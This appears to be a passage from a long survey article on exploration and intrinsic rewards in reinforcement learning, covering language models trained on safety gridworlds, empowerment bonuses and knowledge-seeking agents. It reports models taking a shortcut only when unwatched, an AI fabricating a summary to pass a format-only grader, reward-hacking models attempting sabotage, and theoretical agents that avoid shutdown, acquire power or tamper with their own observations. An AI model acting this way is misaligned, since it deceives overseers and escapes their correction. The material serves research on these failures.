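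Rainbow also learned to rely on exploration. In one room of another puzzle, an opponent hides the reward in whichever of two boxes it expects the agent not to choose, so the agent has to be unpredictable. Rainbow learned to push against a wall until a random exploratory move sent it left or right. This strategy worked reasonably well at first but poorly once the rate of random moves fell towards 1%.

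Leike and colleagues point out that an agent has an incentive to overcome problems like the whisky, because they reduce its reward. It has no such incentive to correct a faulty reward.

### Language models in the same puzzles

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted the puzzles to text and trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on them. They used GRPO with groups of four attempts. The prompt showed the grid and the possible moves but did not explain the goal or the rewards. Before training, all four models scored very poorly on both observed and hidden reward.

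Training raised the observed reward much more than the hidden score. In Absent Supervisor, the two smallest models' hidden scores stayed near zero while their observed rewards rose far above that. Two of the three runs with the 7-billion-parameter model reached an observed reward of about 25 and a hidden score of about 10, while the 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 and 25, respectively. In Boat Race, models of every size learned to move back and forth over one arrow, and the two largest ended with an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden score near 0. The 14-billion-parameter model's runs on these two puzzles stopped before training had fully converged because computing power was limited.

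Çağatan and Zhao attribute the exploit to a failure of exploration. They argue that the models can already read the grid and head for the nearest reward, so they settle on the exploit before trying the intended behaviour. But judging by the rewards in the two puzzles, trying the intended behaviour would often have made little difference.

### What the intended behaviour would have earned

In Boat Race, every second square of the track is an arrow. A boat doing laps therefore gains 3 points and loses 2 every two steps, and so does a boat that moves back and forth over one arrow. Over the 50 steps that Çağatan and Zhao allowed, either routine earns about 25 points. A larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps without any training on the puzzle. Its hidden score was 48, but its observed reward was only 24, hardly more than the 22 from the exploit.

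Training would therefore have done almost nothing to shift a model from the exploit to laps, even if the model had discovered them. GRPO can magnify a small difference in reward because it divides by the standard deviation, but a well-executed exploit earns the same reward as laps. When rewards are equal, the behaviour that is more common early in training tends to become dominant. Exploration could help by making laps common before the exploit takes over, but the reward would not return a model to laps once it had settled on the exploit.

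For Absent Supervisor, Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, gives the payoffs of each path. The short path takes three steps and earns 47 points unwatched or 17 watched. The long path takes nine steps and earns 41 either way. Averaged over watched and unwatched episodes, three simple policies compare as follows:

| Policy | Observed reward | Hidden score |
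|---|---|---|
| Always take the short path | 32 | 17 |
| Take the short path only when unwatched | 44 | 29 |
| Always take the long path | 41 | 41 |

Çağatan and Zhao write that the models never discovered the safe path. If the payoffs in their version are the same, the 14-billion-parameter model must have found it, because a model that always takes the short path can average at most 32, and this one reached about 40. Its scores of 40 and 25 are close to what a model would get by taking the long path when watched and the short one when unwatched. The 7-billion-parameter model's scores of 25 and 10 fit a model that always takes the short path with a few unnecessary steps.

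Finding the long path therefore raises the best available hidden score from 17 to 29, as the model learns to take that path when watched and avoid the penalty. Taking it when unwatched as well would raise the hidden score to 41, but would lower the average observed reward from 44 to 41, so training discourages this change however often the model tries it.

The diagnosis of an exploration failure fits Island Navigation much better. In this puzzle, the agent must reach a goal without entering the surrounding water. Reaching the goal or entering the water ends the episode. The goal earns about 45 points, but most of the models learned to walk into the water, which loses only a few. Suppose three attempts in a group end in the water at −3 points each, and the fourth wanders until time runs out, at −50. The average is −14.75, so training reinforces walking into the water, which scored above it.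 If one of those three attempts reaches the goal instead, the average rises to −2.75, and only the successful attempt is above it. One run with the 14-billion-parameter model learned to reach the goal.

More exploration should therefore improve the hidden score only where the intended behaviour also earns more observed reward than the behaviour it would replace. Otherwise the model needs information that the reward does not contain. When Çağatan and Zhao told an untrained model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, that its task in Boat Race was to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22.

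Gallego provides such information through warnings, which are one-bit signals that mark dangerous actions. After every few attempts, a language model uses its rewards and these warnings to write itself a set of rules. In one puzzle, the shortest route pushes a box into a corner, where it is permanently stuck. This route earns an observed reward of 45 and a hidden score of 35, while a detour earns 43 on both. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash typically found the detour when they received warnings, but typically pushed the box into the corner when they received only rewards.

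The warnings came from the hidden score, so the method needs a monitor that can recognise harm. False alarms on at least 10% of safe steps lowered Claude's hidden score on the box puzzle to 35, the same as with no warnings. Results were less clear in Absent Supervisor, where warnings raised Claude's median hidden score only from 17 to 25, and Gemini's median was already 41 without them.

### Prompts, finer credit and entropy bonuses

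Çağatan and Zhao tried several ways to get the models to explore more. One prompt told the model to consider unexplored areas and question whether the obvious move was best. In Absent Supervisor, the model explored more at first with this prompt, but it settled on the same policy once it found the short path. It made no difference to show the model its last ten steps instead of two, or to train it with a version of GRPO that compares individual steps taken from the same position as well as whole attempts. At least part of the reason is that the short path earns more reward when nobody is watching, and a model that explores thoroughly will still find this.

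They also tried an entropy bonus, a standard way to keep a model's choices varied. Entropy measures how evenly a probability distribution is spread:

entropy = −Σ p ln p,

where the sum runs over all the tokens the model might produce next. Two equally likely tokens have an entropy of 0.69, and a 99:1 split has an entropy of 0.06. The bonus adds this value, multiplied by a weight, to the quantity that training maximises. With a weight of 0.01, the models settled on the same exploits as before. With a weight of 0.1, training broke down and they produced incoherent text.

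Çağatan and Zhao suggest that the bonus encourages the wrong kind of variety. It makes each token less predictable, but trying another route requires a consistent series of choices. Random choices rarely produce such a series, and a language model's sentences would stop making sense long before its choices became random.

*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the single reward with a probability distribution over possible reward functions and scores sets of answers together. If there is a 60% chance that users want a short answer and a 40% chance that they want a detailed one, a model that gives one answer should always give the short one. If it can give two and only the better one counts, it should give one of each, which satisfies the user in either case. This scoring therefore rewards varied answers without a bonus for randomness.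 It can help with a flawed reward only if the distribution gives some weight to what the designers want.

### How training finds exploits

A model can reach the exploits in these puzzles in a few moves, but it may need considerable skill to find one in a realistic task. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) describes a data-entry test in which one of the task files is empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the code that would score its work, saw that it checked only the format of the answers, and invented a summary of the missing article. Some models not trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning made too little progress in such tests to reach the exploit.

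Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared open models from before and after reinforcement learning in four pairs, including DeepSeek V3 and R1. In every pair, the later model exploited flaws in its instructions or scoring more often, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. On average, the rate roughly quadrupled in coding tests and rose by 43% in the others. The training had included many coding problems, so the models may have found similar exploits there. The comparison cannot confirm this because it covers only the models before and after training, and one pair also differed in another kind of training.

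In Anthropic's November 2025 study of reward hacking in production training, MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a pretrained model knowledge of exploits through synthetic documents or prompts, then trained it on real coding tasks where those exploits worked. The model learned to use them and also began to misbehave in other settings, for example by attempting sabotage. Because the model already knew about the exploits, the study is better evidence of what happens after a model finds one than of how often a model would find one unaided during training.

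In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues introduce a mathematical framework for quantifying the training pressures that make some traits more common than others. They want to use these measurements to test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

One such argument is that varied training makes a model more likely to learn a very general exploit, in which it works out what the grader rewards and does that. *Physics of RL* explores this hypothesis with a toy model. A habit that succeeds in one of 100 kinds of task is reinforced only there, while a strategy of doing whatever the grader rewards can be reinforced in all 100. Reward-seeking can therefore start out very rare in the toy model and still dominate after training, provided the tasks are varied enough. If this also holds for real models, designers cannot simply add more kinds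 of task to help a model find intended solutions, because each one with a flawed reward also reinforces attention to the grader.

Exploration can also be too narrow for training to have its intended effect, since a model can be made to under-explore so that training changes it less.

### A bonus for unlikely answers

Training from human feedback usually relies on the language model's own randomness for exploration. The language model writes pairs of answers, people choose the better one, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The language model then trains to earn a high predicted reward without moving too far from a reference model, and the cycle repeats with new answers. If the reference model almost never gives the best answer, people may never see that answer.

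Earlier researchers tried to solve this with a bonus that encourages the reward model to overestimate answers where it has little data. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) proves that the standard form of this bonus has no effect on the final policy under the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model. Under some other penalties, it favours answers that the reference model already gives often. The penalty keeps the language model close to the reference model, so the easiest way to raise the language model's predicted reward is to raise the scores of common answers. Li and colleagues note that some practical versions still worked because they used approximations that changed the bonus.

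Their own bonus lowers the probability of answers that the reference model tends to give. In its simplest form, it is

bonus = −Σ reference probability × current probability,

where the sum runs over possible answers. Suppose the reference model gives answer A 90% of the time and answer B 10%. If the current model does the same, the bonus is −0.82. If it shifts to 80% and 20%, the bonus rises to −0.74. In practice, Li and colleagues apply the bonus only to answers that lost a comparison, so that it does not make preferred answers less likely.

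They tested three versions of the bonus. With the usual penalty, Mistral-Instruct-v0.3 beat its original version in 78.4% of comparisons after training without a bonus and in 79.7% to 81.0% with one. For Llama-3-8B, the bonus raised this figure from 73.1% to between 74.3% and 75.0%. On a separate test with GPT-4 as the judge, two versions of the bonus raised Llama's score and one lowered it. The bonus interfered with learning if it exceeded about 1% of the main training objective.

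The gains were larger when Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,000 mathematics problems that it had failed to solve in two attempts. They then gave the trained model 16 attempts at each problem in three other sets. It solved an average of 57% when trained without the bonus and 62% to 63% when trained with it. A program checked the answers during training, so the model could not improve by persuading a judge that a wrong answer was right.

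In the preference experiments, a reward model took the place of human judges, so the higher win rates do not show that people would prefer the new answers. The bonus is the same for a rare good answer and a rare misleading one. If human judges prefer the misleading one, the next round of training will make it more common.

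## Curiosity and empowerment in a gridworld with lava and ice

A bonus for novelty or surprise draws an agent towards unfamiliar situations, whether or not they are safe. An empowerment bonus rewards the agent for being where its actions have varied and predictable effects, so it might protect the agent even from dangers its designers have not listed. In *From Curiosity to Competence*, Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025) tested both kinds of bonus, separately and together, in a small gridworld where exploring can be fatal.

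### Three rewards in one grid

The world is a grid of ordinary floor, walls, lava and ice. The agent can move forward, turn left or turn right. Stepping into lava kills it and ends the episode, and on ice it cannot control where it ends up. It starts in the upper right corner and can leave only through a narrow gap between walls and lava. From there, it can reach a larger area in the bottom right by a shortcut over the ice or a longer route over ordinary floor.

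The agent receives no task reward. In the first experiment, a state consists of the agent's position and the direction it faces. The agent counts how often each outcome has followed each action in each state, uses these counts to predict what will happen next, and takes the action it expects to yield the most intrinsic reward in the long run.

Novelty depends only on how often the agent has been in a state:

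novelty(s) = −log₂ [N(s) / total visits to all states],

where N(s) is the number of visits to state s. After 1,000 visits in total, a state with 10 visits earns 6.6 and one with 500 earns 1. An icy tile and a floor tile with the same number of visits earn the same.

The information-gain reward is how much the agent expects its predictions for a state and action to change if it tries that action again. It uses the divergence formula from the first section.

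Empowerment measures how much the agent's choice of action determines the next state:

empowerment(s) = max [H(S′) − H(S′ | A)],

where H is entropy in bits, S′ is the next state and A is the action. The first term is large if the agent can reach many different states. The second is the uncertainty that remains about the next state once the agent has chosen its action. The maximum is over all the probabilities with which the agent might choose its actions. These probabilities serve only to measure the state, and the agent does not have to act on them.

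Suppose an agent has two actions, step left and step right. On dry floor both always work, so if the agent chooses each half the time, the first term is 1 bit, the second is 0, and its empowerment is 1 bit. If the floor is slippery and sends the agent the wrong way 10% of the time, the second term rises to 0.47 bits and empowerment falls to 0.53 bits. If the agent slides left or right at random whichever action it takes, its empowerment is zero. A dead agent also has zero empowerment, because none of its actions changes anything, so rewarding empowerment discourages death without a separate penalty for lava.

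### Why the curious agent dies and the cautious one stays put

Mantiuk and colleagues ran each agent for 10,000 steps in each of five rounds. The agent driven by information gain discovered the most states, but it died often. The empowerment agent never died, but only because it stayed where it started. An agent that received the sum of the two rewards explored most of the grid and avoided uncontrollable tiles once it recognised them. It had the best ratio of states discovered to deaths, although the ratio is undefined for an agent that never dies.

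Ice attracts the curious agent because its effects take longer to learn. Moving on a floor tile always has the same result, so the agent's predictions hardly change after the first try. Moving on ice has a random result, like the coin flips in the section on Atari games. The agent learns less from each slip than from the one before, but the gains shrink more slowly than on the floor. The agent therefore keeps returning to the ice to improve its predictions, and sometimes it slides into the lava.

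The formula for empowerment also explains why the other agent stays put. On an ordinary floor tile, the three actions lead to three different states, so empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, and all such tiles are equally good. The agent's model initially gives every next state the same probability, whatever the action. A tile the agent has never tried therefore appears to offer no control, and the agent has no reason to leave a tile it already knows. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) point out in *Empowerment* that the measure was not designed to favour exploration, although it discourages behaviour that gets a robot stuck.

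Adding information gain and empowerment together lets the agent distinguish unfamiliar floor from unfamiliar ice. Suppose a partly explored floor tile and an icy tile each offer 0.5 bits of information gain, but the floor tile has an empowerment of 1.2 and the ice only 0.3. Information gain alone ranks them equally. The sum is 1.7 for the floor tile and 0.8 for the ice, while a fully explored floor tile scores about 1.6. The agent therefore explores the partly explored floor first and prefers even familiar floor to the ice.

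This protection works because the agent in this grid is in the most danger where it has the least control. It would not stop an agent from pulling a lever that reliably starts a fire in another room. The lever would even raise the agent's empowerment if the agent could observe the fire, because it adds another effect the agent can predictably produce.

Death also has little consequence in the experiment, as in Atari games. An agent that discovers 300 states and dies three times has the same ratio of discoveries to deaths as one that discovers 100 and dies once. If death were permanent, only the discoveries before the first death would count. The grid is small enough to show how each reward produces its behaviour, but the results do not indicate how often a real robot with the same rewards would come to harm.

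### An agent that learns what counts as a state

In the second experiment, Mantiuk and colleagues ran DreamerV3 for a million steps on the same grid. This agent learns a compact description of the world from images and predicts how its actions will change the world. The pattern was similar but weaker. The empowerment agent now explored the whole corner room but never got through the gap, while agents with the other rewards did. Combining information gain with empowerment still helped, but less clearly.

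The agent then trained in four other kinds of grid, with or without harmful objects and with or without random changes such as moving walls. It received only intrinsic rewards during training, then only task rewards when it had to reach goals in new layouts. Novelty and information gain prepared it better for predictable grids, and empowerment prepared it better for random ones. Combinations of information gain and empowerment generally did at least as well as either alone.

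The agents' behaviour during training helps explain these results. In predictable grids, the empowerment agent settled into a "comfort zone" far from walls and lava or near its starting point. In random grids, it could not keep control by standing still, so it kept moving and saw more of the grid. The novelty agent saw the least variety. Its learned description of the world kept changing slightly, so familiar scenes still counted as new.

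The information-gain agent got stuck watching randomly moving walls and rarely reached the goal. This resembles the noisy-television problem, which information gain is supposed to avoid. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) gives an example that suggests why the problem still occurred. Before a fair die lands, an agent gives each face a probability of one in six. Seeing the result removes that uncertainty, so the agent gains 2.6 bits from every throw, even the thousandth. It learns the current state of the world each time but nothing new about how dice behave.

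The first experiment and the DreamerV3 agent both used a reward called information gain, but the two rewards differ in the property that was meant to protect the agent from distraction. In the first experiment, the reward measured what the agent learned about the rules of its world, so it fades as the agent learns them. The DreamerV3 agent's reward measured how far each new image changed its estimate of the current state, so the agent can keep earning reward indefinitely from a wall that moves at random.

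### Camping on a toy

Belikov's paper is a tutorial and research agenda that proposes experiments that have not yet been run. It describes several ways an agent can collect intrinsic reward without doing anything useful. Belikov calls empowerment's version of the noisy television problem "camping on a toy". A switch with 16 settings gives the agent 4 bits of control at every step, while a tile with exits in four directions gives it 2. An agent rewarded for empowerment may therefore play with the switch and ignore the rest of the building.

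Two agents can gain empowerment from each other by exchanging meaningless messages. If one sends any of eight messages at random and the other always gives a matching reply, the sender can gain 3 bits of empowerment per exchange. A robot with a notebook can do the same by filling it with random symbols, because the symbols later show which actions it took.

Empowerment measured over too few steps can also miss some of an agent's control. Suppose a display lights up after two button presses if they differ and stays dark if they are the same. Neither press seems to have any effect on its own, because the first changes nothing visible and the result of the second depends on the first. Together they determine the display, so empowerment over two steps is 1 bit. Measuring empowerment over more steps solves this problem but takes far more computation.

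Belikov doubts that a better intrinsic reward alone can prevent camping and proposes changing the environment instead. Each action would use energy, and an agent low on energy would move less reliably, which would lower its empowerment. It would then have to leave its toy to look for food. Other agents could also interrupt it, but the agents might end up each keeping their own toy.

### Three kinds of empowerment for robots

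Rewarding an agent for its own empowerment has very different consequences for safety from rewarding it for someone else's. *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) proposes using both kinds of empowerment. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws require a robot to protect people, obey them and preserve itself, in that order of priority. Salge and Polani argue that current robots cannot reliably interpret words such as "harm", and suggest that a robot instead choose its actions to increase three measurable quantities that capture part of the laws' purpose.

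| Quantity | Whose actions | Whose observations they affect | Intended result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot empowerment | The robot's | The robot's | The robot keeps itself working |
| Human empowerment | The person's | The person's | The robot protects the person and stays out of the way |
| Human-to-robot transfer | The person's | The robot's | The robot stays within the person's influence and responds predictably |

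In one simulation, a laser blocks a person's path but cannot harm the robot. Maximising human empowerment leads the robot to stand in the beam so the person can pass. It has this incentive only when the person is close enough to use the opening. It also has an incentive not to stand right next to the person, where it would be in the way.

In another simulation, these quantities can conflict. The robot switches off whenever a person comes too close, which reduces its own empowerment to zero, so maximising that empowerment would keep the robot away from people. Human-to-robot transfer is higher at the edge of the shutdown zone, because the person can stop the robot by taking a step. Salge and Polani conclude that control over something both parties can affect is limited, so one party gains it at the other's expense.

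Salge and Polani do not present the three quantities as a complete guide to ethical behaviour. The robot has to recognise people and model what they can do and perceive. It also looks only a few steps ahead, so it may protect a freedom that harms the person later. Weighting the quantities is also difficult. If human empowerment always came first, the other two would hardly ever affect the robot's choice. In a video game that used a weighted sum, a computer-controlled companion saved itself while the player took minor damage, and then dealt with the enemies. They note that this broke Asimov's order but may have served the player, who kept a companion.

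### The objection that control is power

The main objection concerns the first row of the table. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measures it as the average reward an agent could obtain across many possible reward functions. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever can expect 0.5 per step. An agent that can choose the best of three states and stay there can expect 0.75, so it has more power.

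They prove that in many environments, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. Suppose an agent can either let someone shut it down, which leaves it in one final state, or carry on and settle in any of three others. If the four states have different rewards and every assignment of those rewards to the states is equally likely, shutdown is the best outcome in only a quarter of cases. An agent that maximises its long-run average reward would avoid shutdown in the other three-quarters, even though none of the reward functions includes a term for survival.

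The theorem covers agents with ordinary goals, for which power is only a means. An agent rewarded for its own empowerment has control as its goal, so it would have this incentive even if most reward functions did not produce it. This conclusion is an inference from the theorem, whose measure of power is not identical to empowerment. Turner and colleagues show that empowerment can rate two states equally when one gives the agent more control over its future path. They also warn that their results concern optimal policies in finite environments, that learned policies are rarely optimal, and that nobody yet understands formally when seeking power takes it from others.

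The objection to empowerment is easy to miss in the lava grid because maximizing empowerment made the agent harmless there. That agent looked one step ahead, had three actions and was alone in the grid. An agent that planned further ahead, among people and machines it could influence, could increase its empowerment by acquiring resources or disabling its off switch.

Turner and colleagues do not apply the objection to human empowerment. They cite work in which maximising human empowerment made agents helpful, and other work in which minimising it made them hostile.

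### Giving people more control

One of the helpful agents they cite comes from *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020), which adds a person's empowerment, multiplied by a weight, to an assistant's reward. The assistant does not need to know the person's goal. In the paper's first test, heavy blocks trap a simulated person in a grid, and the assistant can move the blocks but cannot see that goal.

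When blocks surrounded the person in the centre, the empowerment assistant let them reach the goal in all 100 trials. An assistant that inferred the goal from the person's movements also succeeded every time when it had only two candidate goals and one was correct. Its success rate fell to 55% when neither candidate was correct, and to 50% when it considered every square. This assistant sometimes put a block on the real goal, and the person then stood still, leaving it no further clues. Avoiding this mistake made the empowerment assistant slower, with an average of 4.8 steps to the goal compared with 2.6 for goal inference under ideal conditions.

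Du and colleagues also asked 20 people to land a simulated spacecraft with the help of a software copilot. On average, they landed successfully 17% of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33% of the time with one that had learned to steady the craft after receiving an empowerment bonus. Participants found parts of the task easier with the second copilot, but their ratings of how much control they had did not differ significantly between the two after correction for the number of questions.

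The bonus in this test only roughly approximated human empowerment. It measured how widely the craft's final position varied over ten random simulated flights. Because the pilot and the copilot steered the same craft, the bonus rewarded keeping the craft controllable, regardless of who controlled it. When the bonus had too much weight, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, which kept the craft steady but prevented it from landing.

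Even an accurate measure of one person's empowerment leaves out everyone else. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, added a bystander to small grids in which an assistant moves boxes for its user. In 27% to 56% of layouts, depending on what the assistant was able to do, an assistant that maximised its user's empowerment left the bystander with less empowerment than one acting at random. In one layout, the assistant stayed on the bystander's goal. In another, it left the bystander shut in a corner because freeing them would not have increased the user's empowerment.

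Assistants that inferred the user's goal did this more often, in 49% to 96% of layouts. The 96% came from a version that could freeze the bystander for three steps. With the same ability, the empowerment assistant had its lowest rate, 27%. Yang and colleagues suggest that its calculation of the user's options already assumed the bystander would move at random, so it had less reason to freeze the bystander.

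Rewarding the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment reduced the bystander's disempowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the assistant with the new reward raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and had no significant effect in the rest. But the user reached fewer goals, and Yang and colleagues found no objective way to decide how much weight each person should get.

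Other researchers want to replace the measure. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) bases its measure of human power on people's ability to attain a wide range of goals, and takes account of what they know about the AI's actions. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) criticises the original measure for ignoring the limits of human rationality and for offering no way to combine the empowerment of several people. An assistant that counts every option a person has in theory will overestimate how much control it has given them if they can't work out how to use those options.

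## Knowledge-seeking agents that can tamper with their own observations

An agent that earns intrinsic reward from what it observes might earn more by changing its observations than by exploring. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau examined an extreme case, in which an agent can install a program that rewrites everything it sees. They argued that agents seeking reward, a goal or correct predictions would use the program to deceive themselves, while an agent seeking knowledge would not.

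### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau call the device a delusion box. At every step, the agent outputs an ordinary action and a program for the box. The environment returns an observation, and the box runs the program on it and passes the result to the agent. The initial program leaves observations unchanged, but the agent can replace it with any other, such as one that always shows a full battery. The box represents any shortcut that gives a real agent control over its inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward.

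Ring and Orseau compare four agents modelled on AIXI, the ideal agent that considers all computable worlds. The agents do not know about the box at first, but Ring and Orseau assume the agents have explored enough to think it probably exists. The agents differ only in what they maximise and how far ahead they look.

| Agent | What it maximises | What the box can do for it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The total reward over a fixed number of future steps | Replace every reward with 1, the maximum |
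| Goal-seeking | A single payment when its observations meet the goal, halved for each step of delay | Display the observations that count as success |
| Prediction-seeking | The number of observations it predicts correctly | Display a sequence that is easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | The number of possible worlds its observations will have ruled out by a set future time, weighted by their prior probability | Nothing lasting |

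For the reward-seeker, let P be the probability it assigns to the box's existence, and r the average reward it expects without using the box if there is one. If it tries to use the box, it earns 1 per step if the box exists and at least 0 if not. If it ignores the box, it earns r if the box exists and at most 1 if not. Per step, therefore,

value of using the box ≥ P

value of ignoring the box ≤ P × r + (1 − P).

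The agent is certain to prefer the box once P is greater than P × r + 1 − P, which rearranges to

P > 1 / (2 − r).

For an average reward of 0.5, the threshold is 2/3, and for 0.9 it is about 91%. The agent may start using the box at a lower P, because the calculation assumes that in a world without a box, it would earn perfect rewards by not trying to use one. If it would average 0.5 in either kind of world without trying to use the box, it would use the box as soon as P exceeded 0.5.

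The goal-seeker can need much less evidence that the box exists before using it. Suppose the agent would take ten steps to actually reach the goal, but the box could display a fake success in three. Each step of delay halves the reward, so the fake success is worth 2⁷ = 128 times as much as the real one. The agent will use the box once it assigns a probability above 1/128 to the box existing.

The prediction-seeker can discover that it has a box long before it understands the rest of the world. Each wrong prediction rules out possible worlds that together hold at least half of the remaining probability. If the agent's prior gives worlds with a box a combined probability of one in 1,000, it needs about ten errors to conclude that it is in one of them. If the true world has a prior probability of one in a million, the agent needs about 20 errors to identify it. The agent can therefore stop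 learning halfway and program the box to show something predictable.

Ring and Orseau compare this behaviour to human drug use. The reward-seeker has to falsify only its reward, so it can still see everything else. The other two have to replace their observations, so they can no longer see the world.

### Why the knowledge-seeker looks at the world

Suppose a knowledge-seeker knows that it has a box that can replace its observations, and it considers eight possible worlds equally likely. Each look at the world rules out half of those that remain, so after three looks only one is left. If the agent instead programs the box to show a blue screen, it would see a blue screen in all eight worlds, so seeing one rules out none of them. The agent might try the box to find out how it works, but using it all the time would block the observations that distinguish the eight worlds.

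In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau says that an agent cannot give itself new knowledge by tampering with its observations, because it already knows what it would put in them. He suspects that knowledge-seeking is the only non-trivial goal that an agent cannot fake in this way.

Ring and Orseau make this argument only for an agent that already knows its environment. Such an agent can still seek knowledge in their formal sense. This is because it predicts the results of its actions using the true environment, but scores those results by how many environments they would rule out for an agent with the original prior. Ring and Orseau expect a learning agent to behave similarly. Hibbard (2012) notes in *Model-based Utility Functions* that their arguments, though written formally, are not complete proofs.

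Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, also from 2011, develops the agent further as one that needs no teacher to supply rewards. Later work supports the expectation about learners, within limits. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) cites proofs that knowledge-seekers are strongly asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable worlds, where the same actions always have the same results. In such a world, a learner will eventually seek knowledge about as well as possible from whatever situation it has reached.

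### Noise that counts as knowledge

The restriction to deterministic worlds matters because the first knowledge-seeker earns its score from observations it considered improbable. In a deterministic world, these occur only when the agent is unsure which world it is in, but a random world can also produce them by chance.

An example with two coins shows the difference. The agent knows that the first coin is fair and that the second has either two heads or two tails, with equal odds. Both have a 50% chance of landing heads on the next flip, so the first version of the agent values the two flips equally. But only flipping the second coin teaches the agent something about the world's rules, because it reveals whether that coin has two heads or two tails. After that flip, the second coin's results are predictable, and the first version of the agent can go on flipping the fair coin forever.

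Orseau acknowledges in the interview that this agent might stare at a detuned television forever, and that one could well call this self-delusion. The same flaw affects the argument about the delusion box. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that the argument may require a box that cannot produce random output. Otherwise, the agent can program the box to generate static and collect improbable observations without looking at the world.

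Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, repaired the agent by rewarding expected information gain about which environment it is in:

expected gain = Σ w(v) × D(v, average prediction),

where w(v) is the probability the agent gives to environment v, and D is the divergence between what v predicts and the average prediction over all environments, weighted by their probabilities. For the fair coin, every environment predicts 50:50, and so does the average, so the gain is zero. For the trick coin, one environment is certain of heads and the other of tails, while the average is 50:50. Each has a divergence of 1 bit from the average, and the expected gain is 1 bit.

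By the same formula, static from the delusion box has no value once the agent knows how the box works, because any given picture has the same probability in every remaining environment. For the same reason, the repaired agent would not get stuck watching randomly moving walls, unlike the DreamerV3 agent in the previous section.

Orseau and colleagues also show that the agent learns to predict the results of actions it does not take and avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. In a trap where every action has the same result, prediction would be easy, but there would be nothing to learn. Avoiding traps in this way protects the agent only if it can recognise them beforehand. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* describes how agents that have to try everything explore until they are destroyed or disabled.

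### The agents in a browser

Aslanides (2016) built small versions of three knowledge-seeking agents that run in a web browser, in *AIXIJS*. Two of them seek improbable observations, as the first knowledge-seeker does. "Square" scores an observation by the negative of its probability, and "Shannon" by the negative logarithm of its probability. The third is the repaired agent.

In a demonstration called "Hooked on noise", all three agents start in a maze on a 10 × 10 grid, next to a tile that produces random observations. The Square and Shannon agents stay to watch the tile and never explore the maze. The repaired agent ignores the tile and explores normally.

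Aslanides also tested the agents without the noisy tile. The only random object in this grid was a dispenser that paid out 75% of the time. The table shows how much of the reachable grid each agent had visited after 200 steps, averaged over 50 runs. In one version, the agents treated each tile as a separate unknown that might hold a dispenser. In the other, they knew there was exactly one dispenser and only had to learn where it was.

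| Agent | Each tile a separate unknown | One dispenser, location unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired agent | 98.8% | 77.2% |
| Square | 86.9% | 66.2% |
| Shannon | 72.7% | 65.9% |

The second column is lower because the agents have nothing left to learn once they find the dispenser. The repaired agent then moves at random, since no action can give it new information. Square and Shannon stay at the dispenser, whose irregular payouts are the only noise left. The gap between Square and Shannon in the first column probably comes from the planning software, which works poorly with scores that have no upper limit.

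The Square and Shannon agents even collected more reward than an agent designed to seek it. Their reward was high because the only source of noise happened to be the only source of reward. Aslanides could not explain why the reward-seeker did so much worse, and considered a bug possible but unlikely.

In another demonstration, a reward-seeking agent has something like a delusion box, a tile that lets it alter its sensors so that every observation carries a reward of about 10¹⁶, compared with 100 from the dispenser. The agent searches for the dispenser until the tile is within six steps, which is as far ahead as it can plan, and then goes straight to the tile. Afterwards it has no reason to do anything useful, because every action earns the maximum reward.

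To value each imagined observation, the repaired agent has to work out how all its beliefs would change, so the computation needed for planning grows with the square of the number of hypotheses. With 100 hypotheses, planning can take up to 100 times as much computation as it does for a reward-seeker. The ideal version, which considers all computable worlds, cannot run on any computer.

### When something can destroy the agent

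An agent that cannot die risks nothing by falsifying its own observations, so Ring and Orseau placed the agent's code inside the world, where events could alter or delete it. For comparison, they defined a survival agent, which scores 1 at each step if its code is unchanged and 0 otherwise.

The reward-seeker becomes a survival agent. In Ring and Orseau's simplified case, the intact agent gets the maximum reward from the box at every step, and any change to its code produces a "simpleton" that repeats one action and gets no reward. The agent can lose reward only if its code changes, so its best policy is to protect the code. The argument again applies only to an agent that knows its world, and Ring and Orseau assume that a learner would come to behave the same way.

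The goal-seeker might first look for a safe place to use the box. Ring and Orseau suggest that it could make itself safe by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. The prediction-seeker has a harder choice because it has to look at the world to notice dangers, but every real observation may cause a prediction error.

The knowledge-seeker also has to protect its code, because an altered agent might stop choosing informative actions. Ring and Orseau expect this to make it somewhat more timid. But it gains nothing from staying intact unless it keeps learning, so it does not turn into a survival agent. They conclude that a knowledge-seeker may be the most suitable design for artificial general intelligence, because it is the only one that behaves as designed.

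### What designers want besides knowledge

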